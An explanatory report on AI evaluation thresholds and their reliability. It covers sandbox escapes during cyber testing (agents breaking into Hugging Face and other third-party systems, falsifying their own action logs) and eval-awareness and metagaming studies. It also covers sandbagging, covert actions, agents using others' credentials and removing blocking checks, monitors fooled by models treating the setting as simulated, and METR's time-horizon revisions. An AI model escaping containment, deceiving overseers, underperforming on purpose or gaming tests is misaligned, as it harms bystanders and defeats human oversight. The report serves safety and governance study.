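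If this kind of cheating succeeded, a test score would be useless as a threshold, because an agent could pass a task that nobody can solve. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An evaluator who suspected the score and read the transcript instead might therefore also have been misled.

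A correct score could still have understated the danger. ExploitGym gives each agent its own task, but METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes novel attacks on hardened targets, and its report on the incident describes a successful attack on "hardened production environments". A threshold based on how a single agent performs could miss a group capable of such an attack.

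Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 26 May, agents in training runs got onto the internet through the package store, and around that time an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

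A rule to halt testing after any unapproved internet access until someone has explained the access would have applied in May. Such a rule is also an evaluation threshold, but it governs the test rather than the model's release.

METR's figures are the best independent evidence about the attack, but METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and says those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, which covered only a short period in July (Fortune, 2026). The inquiry did not cover the May warnings or OpenAI's response, so the account of them relies on OpenAI's own statements. There is some reason to believe that account because it reflects poorly on the company.

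### Two in 100,000 or eight in 100

Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. Those incidents involved six runs, which is about 4.3 per 100,000. AISI's figure also counts runs, and its 10 in 122, or 8.2 per 100, is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run.

| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with an incident | 6 | 10 |
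| Rate | 4.3 per 100,000 | 8.2 per 100 |
| Internet access | Possible, because of errors | Deliberate |
| What the model was told | No internet access | Access available, uses not specified |
| What counts as an incident | Breaking into a real organisation's systems | Any action outside the test's scope |

Anthropic's total of 141,006 runs includes every run in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, even if the model never looked for a connection and so had no chance to misuse one. The 1,900-fold difference in incident rates therefore doesn't show that AISI's testing was that much more dangerous. If only 73 of Anthropic's runs had offered a real opportunity, its six incidents would match AISI's rate, but nobody has published the actual number.

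The two counts also measure different outcomes. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic's three incidents were all successful break-ins. AISI's rate would be much lower if it counted only successful break-ins, and Anthropic's might be higher if it included failed attempts.

AISI's average also depends on which models it tested. Mythos 5 had incidents in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%), and the other five models had none in 44. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the average would have been more than twice as high.

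The runs were also not independent. One of AISI's agents left public notes, accounts and files that later agents found and reused, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined one attack through the message board. The 3/n rule and the usual confidence intervals assume independent trials. When agents can learn from one another, a single failure can spread, and a long series of runs without a failure is weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent runs would be.

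The fourth Anthropic incident came from transcripts outside the 141,006, so it cannot be added to the other three. But its discovery suggests that the original rate was a minimum.

Even Anthropic's low rate is a problem at this scale of testing, since another 141,006 runs under the same conditions would lead to about six more break-ins. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had dropped below one in 100,000, Anthropic would need about 300,000 independent runs without a break-in, all under conditions in which one could happen.

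### Different failures, different remedies

Checking the network settings against the plan would have exposed the open connection at Irregular. It would not have helped AISI, whose settings were as intended, or OpenAI, whose agents got out through unknown flaws in software they were allowed to use. A stronger sandbox (the sealed environment in which agents run) would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, which had chosen to let its agents out.

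AISI is therefore restricting which parts of the internet its agents can contact, and will require a justification each time it grants access. OpenAI proposes several independent barriers, so that a single unknown flaw is not enough for a model to escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger isolation for high-risk tests and rules for outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, these evaluators must block internet access, and they must verify the block before each evaluation. They must also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test.

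Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Both Anthropic and AISI now want evaluators to confirm that a task has a legitimate solution. This takes little effort and removes one of the main reasons for a model to search outside the test environment.

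Live monitoring would help with all three kinds of failure. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity three days after it began, and staff ended the runs within an hour. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Anthropic took about three months to find an incident from April and about seven months to find the one from January. The first two affected companies it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

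Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens and ends the task. It also tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic reports that the new blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably, but the company already knew what those incidents looked like.

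### The cost of pausing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It restarted internal ones after a brief pause, and by 31 August it had allowed outside evaluators to resume. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. AISI halted related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

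For up to 39 days, outside evaluators could not produce new cyber results on Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic has not listed the measurements it missed. A pause matters most for a model that finishes training during it, because the developer cannot apply a cyber threshold to a model that has no score. The developer must then wait, rely on its own tests or an older model's results, or use a precautionary trigger.

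Some of the loss will remain after the pause ends. If a model tested with internet access in July completes more of a cyber range than a newer model tested without it in September, the newer model may be weaker, or it may just have lacked the tools. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations by rerunning the older model without internet access. Until they do, a threshold based on the July results may be too high for the September test, which would let dangerous models through.

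### Rebuilding the incidents in a closed simulation

Anthropic has built simulations that reproduce parts of the incidents to try to get similar evidence without putting anyone at risk. In one, the model can solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope, onto a realistic but fake internet. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

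These percentages are a poor guide to how models would behave on the real internet. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it also correctly described at least part of the setting as fake in its reasoning. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which limits what a safe replica can show.

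The result also depends on which incident the simulation copies. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated platform. A version of Opus trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. The simulation can therefore elicit attacks, and the result gives Anthropic some reason to suspect that flawed training tasks contribute to such behaviour. But a developer that relied on this simulation alone would have cleared Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems in a different test.

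### Who bears the risk of testing

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stress that the test conditions differed from ordinary use. The public cannot use these models with the classifiers off, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Anthropic also found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked all of its first three incidents. The figure of 8 in 100 therefore does not measure how often customers' agents will attack strangers.

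The tests lacked safeguards that are present in ordinary use, which makes their results unrepresentative of that use and also made the tests dangerous to outsiders. Hugging Face, the open-source maintainer and the owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package were affected as bystanders, not as customers. They had not agreed to the tests and could not see them taking place.

Evaluators can reply that everyone benefits from learning what a model can do before criminals get hold of it, and AISI's disclosure did give other organisations a warning they could use. This is a good argument for testing but a much weaker one for exposing outsiders, because evaluators mostly want the internet for tools and documentation, and they could supply much of that through copies or a short list of approved sites. The tests would be less realistic and scores might fall, but evaluators can allow for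 that by setting a lower threshold. That would burden developers with more false alarms instead of putting outsiders at risk.

Evaluators can't get advance consent from everyone an agent could affect when it can reach the whole internet, so outsiders depend on what evaluators do afterwards. AISI notified GitHub, the platform hosting the open-source project, and the users its agents had contacted. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four incidents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had taken the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, and that the case is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. Laws on real-world testing answer only some of these questions.

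Public accounts of the incidents vary in how much an outsider can check. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to cover more than the sequence of events, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. In contrast, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* drew criticism for omitting dates and the names of those responsible for the fixes. One critic told The Record, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular has promised a white paper on secure testing, including standards for when evaluators should allow internet access.

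## How models behave under test and in production

Models partly recognized that Anthropic's cyber incidents were simulated, so the results could not show how the same models would act on a real network. To learn that, researchers have to compare records of what a model does in a test with records of what it does in similar situations in ordinary use. Two researchers published such a comparison on OpenAI's research blog in November 2026.

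### Six models that did worse under test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents doing long tasks decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. They define the eval-production gap as the difference between a model's performance in an evaluation and its performance on decisions in production (ordinary use) "that test a comparable distinction". According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the evaluation was called Respect Warnings, and the production cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

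All six models did worse in the evaluation than in production, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being checked. For that reason, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 account of the company's methods, calls the result "somewhat surprising".

Depending on the model, 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation attempts included reasoning in which the model wrote that it was in an evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production attempts.

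The production figures are false alarms, in which models mistook real use for a test, and earlier research found the same error. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Yet all the models guessed "test" more often than they should have. A programming session that contains a warning probably also looks more like a test than most sessions do.

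### How well the cases match

Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen describe the matching between test and production cases as approximate. This is a serious limitation because developers often write a safety test to provoke a failure they have already seen, so its cases may be harder than those customers produce.

A model might heed 90% of plain warnings and 40% of ambiguous ones, whether or not it is being tested. If 80% of the test cases are ambiguous, it heeds the warning in 50% of them (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40). If only 20% of the production cases are ambiguous, it heeds the warning in 80%. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of cases.

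The right answer may also be less certain in production, where a user can have a good reason to override a warning that a test-writer would want the agent to obey. All six models came from one developer and were given only one test, so the size of the gap may be different for other developers' models or other kinds of safety test.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to the models often misjudging what the test was measuring. Infobae reports that attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model inferred the correct objective, 22.8% when it inferred the opposite one, and 46.1% overall.

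The opposite objective was resisting prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an agent will read. If a file contains a warning not to touch a database, an agent that thinks the test is about heeding warnings will comply, but one that thinks it is about prompt injection may treat the warning as an attack and ignore it.

These percentages alone do not show that the guess caused the behaviour, since a model that is good at working out what a test is for may also be good at judging warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. These shifts all occurred within the evaluation, so a difference in difficulty between test and production cases cannot explain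 them.

The lack of an effect from the bare announcement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most attempts already included a remark that this was a test. The announcement could have been new information in at most 16% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. Naming the correct objective is close to giving an instruction, since telling a model that the test measures respect for warnings more or less amounts to telling it to respect them.

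Misjudged objectives could account for the whole gap only under strong assumptions. If the models had inferred the correct objective on every attempt and succeeded at the 61.3% rate, overall success would have risen by about 15 points, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. A model that had always inferred the opposite objective could have gained up to 38.5 points, just enough to close the largest gap. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often voiced incorrect objectives. But unless those models were wrong nearly every time, something else must have contributed, and harder test cases are the obvious candidate.

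### What the gap does to a pass mark

Suppose a regulator wants agents to heed warnings at least 70% of the time in production but has only test scores. The table converts three test scores into production estimates, using the smallest and largest gaps.

| Test score | Production rate, smallest gap | Production rate, largest gap | Against a 70% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 67% | fails with either gap |
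| 46% | 56% | 83% | depends on the gap |
| 62% | 72% | 99% | passes with either gap |

A model that scores 46% might fall well short of the requirement or clear it comfortably. Adding the midpoint of the two gaps, 23.8 points, gives 69.8%, which doesn't settle the question. Any score between about 33% and 60% leaves the same uncertainty. To resolve it, the regulator would need to know that particular model's gap, which the developer cannot measure until people are using the model.

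The range is based on six models. If a seventh were drawn at random from the same pool, it would be as likely as any of the others to have the smallest or largest gap, so its gap would have a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of falling outside the range. A new model is not a random draw from that pool, so the range is even less reliable for new models.

The regulator could also ignore the gap and require 70% on the test. This would be strict for these six models, since one that scored 70% on the test would heed warnings at least 80% of the time in production. The regulator would hold back some models that behave well enough but would not approve any that don't. That is tolerable where approving a bad model is much worse than holding back a good one, but the rule relies on every future model also doing worse under test than in production.

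Comparing models with one another is easier than judging them against a fixed threshold. OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the evaluation also tended to do better in production, and takes this as a sign that the test is still informative. With gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 points between test and production scores, two models could swap ranks in production only if their test scores were within 27.2 points of each other. A developer can therefore use the test to detect when a new version is much worse than the last, even if nobody knows what either score means in absolute terms.

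### Tests that made models look better

Other researchers have found the expected effect. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* covers a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

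The models often speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement from training may therefore disappear in production. If the threshold for covert actions were 1% of cases, o3 would pass at 0.4%, but a rate three times as high in production would exceed it.

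The two studies could be reconciled if models act on their best guess about what the evaluator wants, scoring higher when the guess is right and lower when it is wrong. A model that spots a test for lying can easily work out that honesty is the right answer, but a warning in the middle of a task can be read in two ways. No one has yet tested this explanation by running the same models on both kinds of test.

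Awareness of being tested affects some models far more than others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that tempts agents to take an illegitimate shortcut. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

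peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. It still shows how much can depend on a test's wording. If the threshold allowed shortcuts in 10% of runs, one sentence would decide whether Fable 5.2 passed, while Fable 5.1 would fail either way. The added line also told the model roughly what was under examination, so it is closer to Hsu and Arnesen's stated objective than to their bare announcement.

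### Metagaming

The term "evaluation awareness" covers only part of what some models do. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses a broader term from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario it has been given. For example, it may consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or whether a monitor will see that it broke an instruction. It may do this in training, in a test or in production, and it may be wrong about how the scoring works.

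Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced the habit through the stage of o3's training in which OpenAI rewarded the model for solving hard problems, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), the share of attempts in which o3 remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tests. Metagaming more broadly increased on both alignment and capability tests. In one test, metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

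Behaviour did not reliably get better or worse as models did more metagaming, which is reasoning about who might be checking and what would earn a reward. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. o3 metagamed more and more during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

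In a test of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment, and its remarks about evaluation became more common as training went on. The remarks did not increase when researchers instead told it that scoring below that level would block deployment.

OpenAI's later training, which included alignment training, affected metagaming differently across three tests. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% of attempts to 54.5% by the time of release, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming changed little, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

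The log result may be a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learnt to act well for the right reasons or had learnt to stop writing down its metagaming. They also sampled OpenAI's internal Codex traffic and confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations. Hsu and Arnesen found far higher production rates, probably because they selected situations with warnings or obstacles and because the two studies used different measures and models.

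### Awareness that a model does not voice

If models can recognise a test without writing so, counts of test awareness based on their written reasoning are too low. Anthropic tries to address this by also examining a model's internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how it does so for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

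cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says very little about what the awareness did. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader cannot correct the audit's results. Imagine that the audit had found serious misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts. If awareness had suppressed all misbehaviour in the 43%, the 2% would have come entirely from the remaining 57%, where the rate would be about 3.5%. If awareness had provoked all of it, the rate in the remaining transcripts would be zero. A limit of 3% would fall between those two answers.

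Even the 3.5% figure assumes that the model was just as inclined to misbehave in the transcripts where awareness made no difference, and that the internal readings caught every case where awareness did make a difference. Anthropic does not claim that the readings caught every case. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

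### Recognition, training and selection

Adaptation can take several routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

A model can recognize during a test that it is being tested, even though it is the same model that people use. It picks up on cues such as inconsistent replies from its tools, synthetic data or an obstacle that seems deliberate. The remedy is to make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, which OpenAI found seems to reduce awareness considerably. However, an environment that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

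A developer who catches a model misbehaving in production may turn the incident into an evaluation and keep adjusting the model until its score improves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this could favour models that are good at detecting when they are being watched. A model that passes alignment training by guessing which answers the grader will score highly earns the same reward as one that follows the developer's principles.

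Training can tie a model's behaviour closely to grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the version of Opus that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks, which attacked a simulated Hugging Face, did no worse than ordinary Opus on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible, so an evaluator who ran only the ordinary tests would have cleared it.

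Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests also removing descriptions of specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Unlike secrecy, this would let evaluators keep publishing their methods for others to check. Cam considers it technically feasible but admits that the case for it rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Removing the descriptions also would not stop a model from noticing that the data it is given is fake.

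Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a test can make the result misleading, even if no version recognises the test and no one trains on it. Suppose a developer has five versions, each of which would heed warnings 65% of the time both in production and in the test. The developer tests each on 100 cases and releases the best. Scores will vary by chance by about 5 points either way, and the best of the five will average about 70.5%. Any one version has about a 17% chance of reaching a pass mark of 70%, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one will. If an evaluator retests the chosen version on just 100 new cases, its chance of passing returns to about 17%.

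### What OpenAI expects of fixed tests

OpenAI has concluded that fixed tests are useful but insufficient. It says in its December account that it relies on proxies because it cannot put a model in every possible situation. A fixed set of tasks lets OpenAI track a known failure from one model to the next and notice if it returns, but the tasks give a poor estimate of how often a model will misbehave in production. That estimate may be too high or too low if the model is aware that it is being tested.

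A fixed test also covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that when staff tried a model built for very long tasks, they saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added closer monitoring before restoring limited use.

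It therefore supplements fixed tests with observation during training and use, and with auditing agents that have a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings are good evidence that such failures are possible, but they are hard to compare with a threshold stated as a rate, because an auditor that searches harder will probably find more failures in the same model.

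Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between models' behavior in evaluations and in production. That would give evaluators a correction for each model already in use. For an unreleased model, they would still have to use a correction from its predecessors, and one taken from Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

### Strategic classification and safety margins

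Strategic classification is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies how subjects respond to a published cut-off. In the usual set-up, a decision-maker announces a rule to the subjects, such as "pass at 70". Each subject can raise its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, but will do so only if passing is worth more than what it must give up. The decision-maker can anticipate this and move the cut-off.

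Suppose passing is worth 10 units to a developer and each extra point on the test costs 1 unit, so no developer will pay for more than 10 extra points. The regulator wants to approve systems whose true rate of good behaviour is at least 70%.

| True rate | Cut-off 70, 1 unit per point | Cut-off 80, 1 unit per point | Cut-off 80, half a unit per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | held back | held back | held back |
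| 64% | passes (miss) | held back | passes (miss) |
| 68% | passes (miss) | held back | passes (miss) |
| 74% | passes | passes after buying 6 points | passes after buying 6 points |
| 90% | passes | passes | passes |

With the cut-off at 70, the systems at 64% and 68% pass by gaming the test. If the cut-off is raised by 10 points, they fail, and the regulator approves exactly the systems it wants. But if gaming the test becomes half as expensive, developers can afford to add 20 points to a system's score, and the same two systems pass again.

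If no system can inflate its score by more than B points, a cut-off of 70 + B guarantees that every system that passes has a true rate of at least 70%. If the possible inflation has no known limit, no cut-off gives that guarantee, because a system with a true rate of 20% could score 100% and pass any cut-off.

A margin also penalises developers who do not game the test. In the example, the developer of the system at 74% has to spend 6 units on extra points that do not make the system safer. If the developer refuses, the system scores 74% and the regulator holds it back.

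Selection among versions comes closest to meeting the condition for a fixed margin. Choosing the best of five versions inflates the score by about 5.5 points on average with 100 test cases, and by less than 3 with 400. Chance can produce a larger error, but a statistician can calculate how often. Evaluators have only past measurements to estimate the error that arises when a model recognizes a test. In peralice's task, mentioning the benchmark lowered the rate of shortcuts by 4 points for Fable 5.1 and by 27 for Fable 5.2, so a 10-point margin would have been ample for Fable 5.1 but far too small for Fable 5.2.

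The theory describes developers better than it describes models. It assumes that subjects know the rule and respond to it competently, but Hsu and Arnesen's models often misread the test and scored lower as a result. A developer could raise the score on Respect Warnings with very little effort by writing the correct objective into the prompt. A regulator who relied on that test would have to set the wording of the prompt as well as the pass mark.

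For a test of dangerous capability, the margin has to go the other way, because a low score means release. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers it possible for a model to underperform on such a test, either because people instruct it to or by its own choice, and that one motive could be to improve its chances of deployment. If a model can hide at most 10 points of ability, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 ensures that any model whose true score is 60 or more still triggers the safeguards. The lower cut-off also catches models that hide nothing and score between 50 and 60. No cut-off above zero will catch a model that can hide all its ability.

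## METR's time-horizon measure and its revisions

A margin of 10 points or 10 hours is meaningful only while the scale stays the same. METR has revised its best-known scale, the time horizon, several times since 2025, and each revision gave unchanged models different scores. METR published the old and new figures side by side, so anyone can work out how the revisions would have affected a threshold.

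*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week.

### From human working times to a horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

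The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives for this curve can be rearranged as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β.

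In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks.

| Human time | Passes out of 10 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Each task is four times as long as the one before, and the odds of success fall by a factor of four each time, so β is 1 and h is two hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, which is 30 minutes here. In general, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a flatter slope of 0.5 and the same h, the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

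METR fits the curve by choosing the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, it randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third and always failed another third. The people METR timed were also new to the work, so their times are closer to those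 of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project. In notes on the measure's limitations published in January (METR, 2026), one of its main designers complains that many people overstate its precision.

### Time Horizon 1.1

That same month, METR (2026) released a new version of the test suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily exploit it. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

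| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The interval around the estimate also narrowed, and its upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

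GPT-5 would have been under a three-hour threshold on the old suite but over it on the new one. To keep the rule equally strict, the developer would have to convert the three hours to the new scale, which is possible only if older models have been re-measured on the new suite. Converting with GPT-5's two scores gives about 4 hours 40 minutes, and converting with Opus 4.5's gives about 3 hours 20 minutes. Any threshold between those two figures would be defensible.

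METR re-measured only 14 of 33 models. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or had never been close to the frontier. Each model a developer withdraws leaves one fewer point of comparison, so a developer that ties a threshold to a test has a reason to keep a few old models available to evaluators.

METR had also changed its testing software, which could have caused some of the changes. To check, it ran the old tasks on the new software, and Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes, compared with 289 on the old software. The new tasks therefore seem to account for the model's rise to 320 minutes, although chance variation between runs could explain some of it.

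The revision lowered older models' scores and raised newer ones', which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours takes about 2.9 doublings, or nearly 16 months at the old rate and 12.5 months at the new one. For models released since 2024, the new suite gives a doubling time of 89 days, which would leave the developer 8.5 months to prepare its safeguards.

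### The March 2026 correction and other choices

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep slopes and so made the fitted curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, a curve that is too flat falls too slowly beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so it reaches 50% at too long a task length. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to reduce a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours. A model could therefore have dropped below a 13-hour threshold without any new evidence about its abilities. METR could recalculate every horizon from stored results, so the revision required no new tests and kept old and new models on the same scale.

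The analyst who explained the correction also tried other reasonable choices. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at the time.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Perfect results on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
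| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the horizon fell even though the analyst had changed only failures to passes. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the point at which it crosses 50%, so removing those failures can lower the horizon. Under a 10-hour threshold, a developer could therefore avoid the safeguards by making its model more reliable on trivial tasks. The shared slope best predicted results on task families the analyst had left out of the fit, which is a fair argument for using it.

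All these figures are within METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. The METR analyst thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of method.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons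 by 28% to 47%, whereas most of the METR analyst's alternatives lowered them.

These results support using time horizons to forecast when models will be several times more capable than they are now. They give much weaker support to a rule that changes a developer's obligations at exactly 40 hours. The forecast also assumes that METR did not give the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not check this, and the doubling time could change if the assumption is wrong.

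### The ceiling

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. If the model in the three-task example had passed all 30 attempts, a horizon of 100 hours would fit the results better than 50 hours, and 1,000 hours would fit better still. Those results could only show that the horizon is probably above some value, much as a clean driving record only shows that the failure rate is probably below some value.

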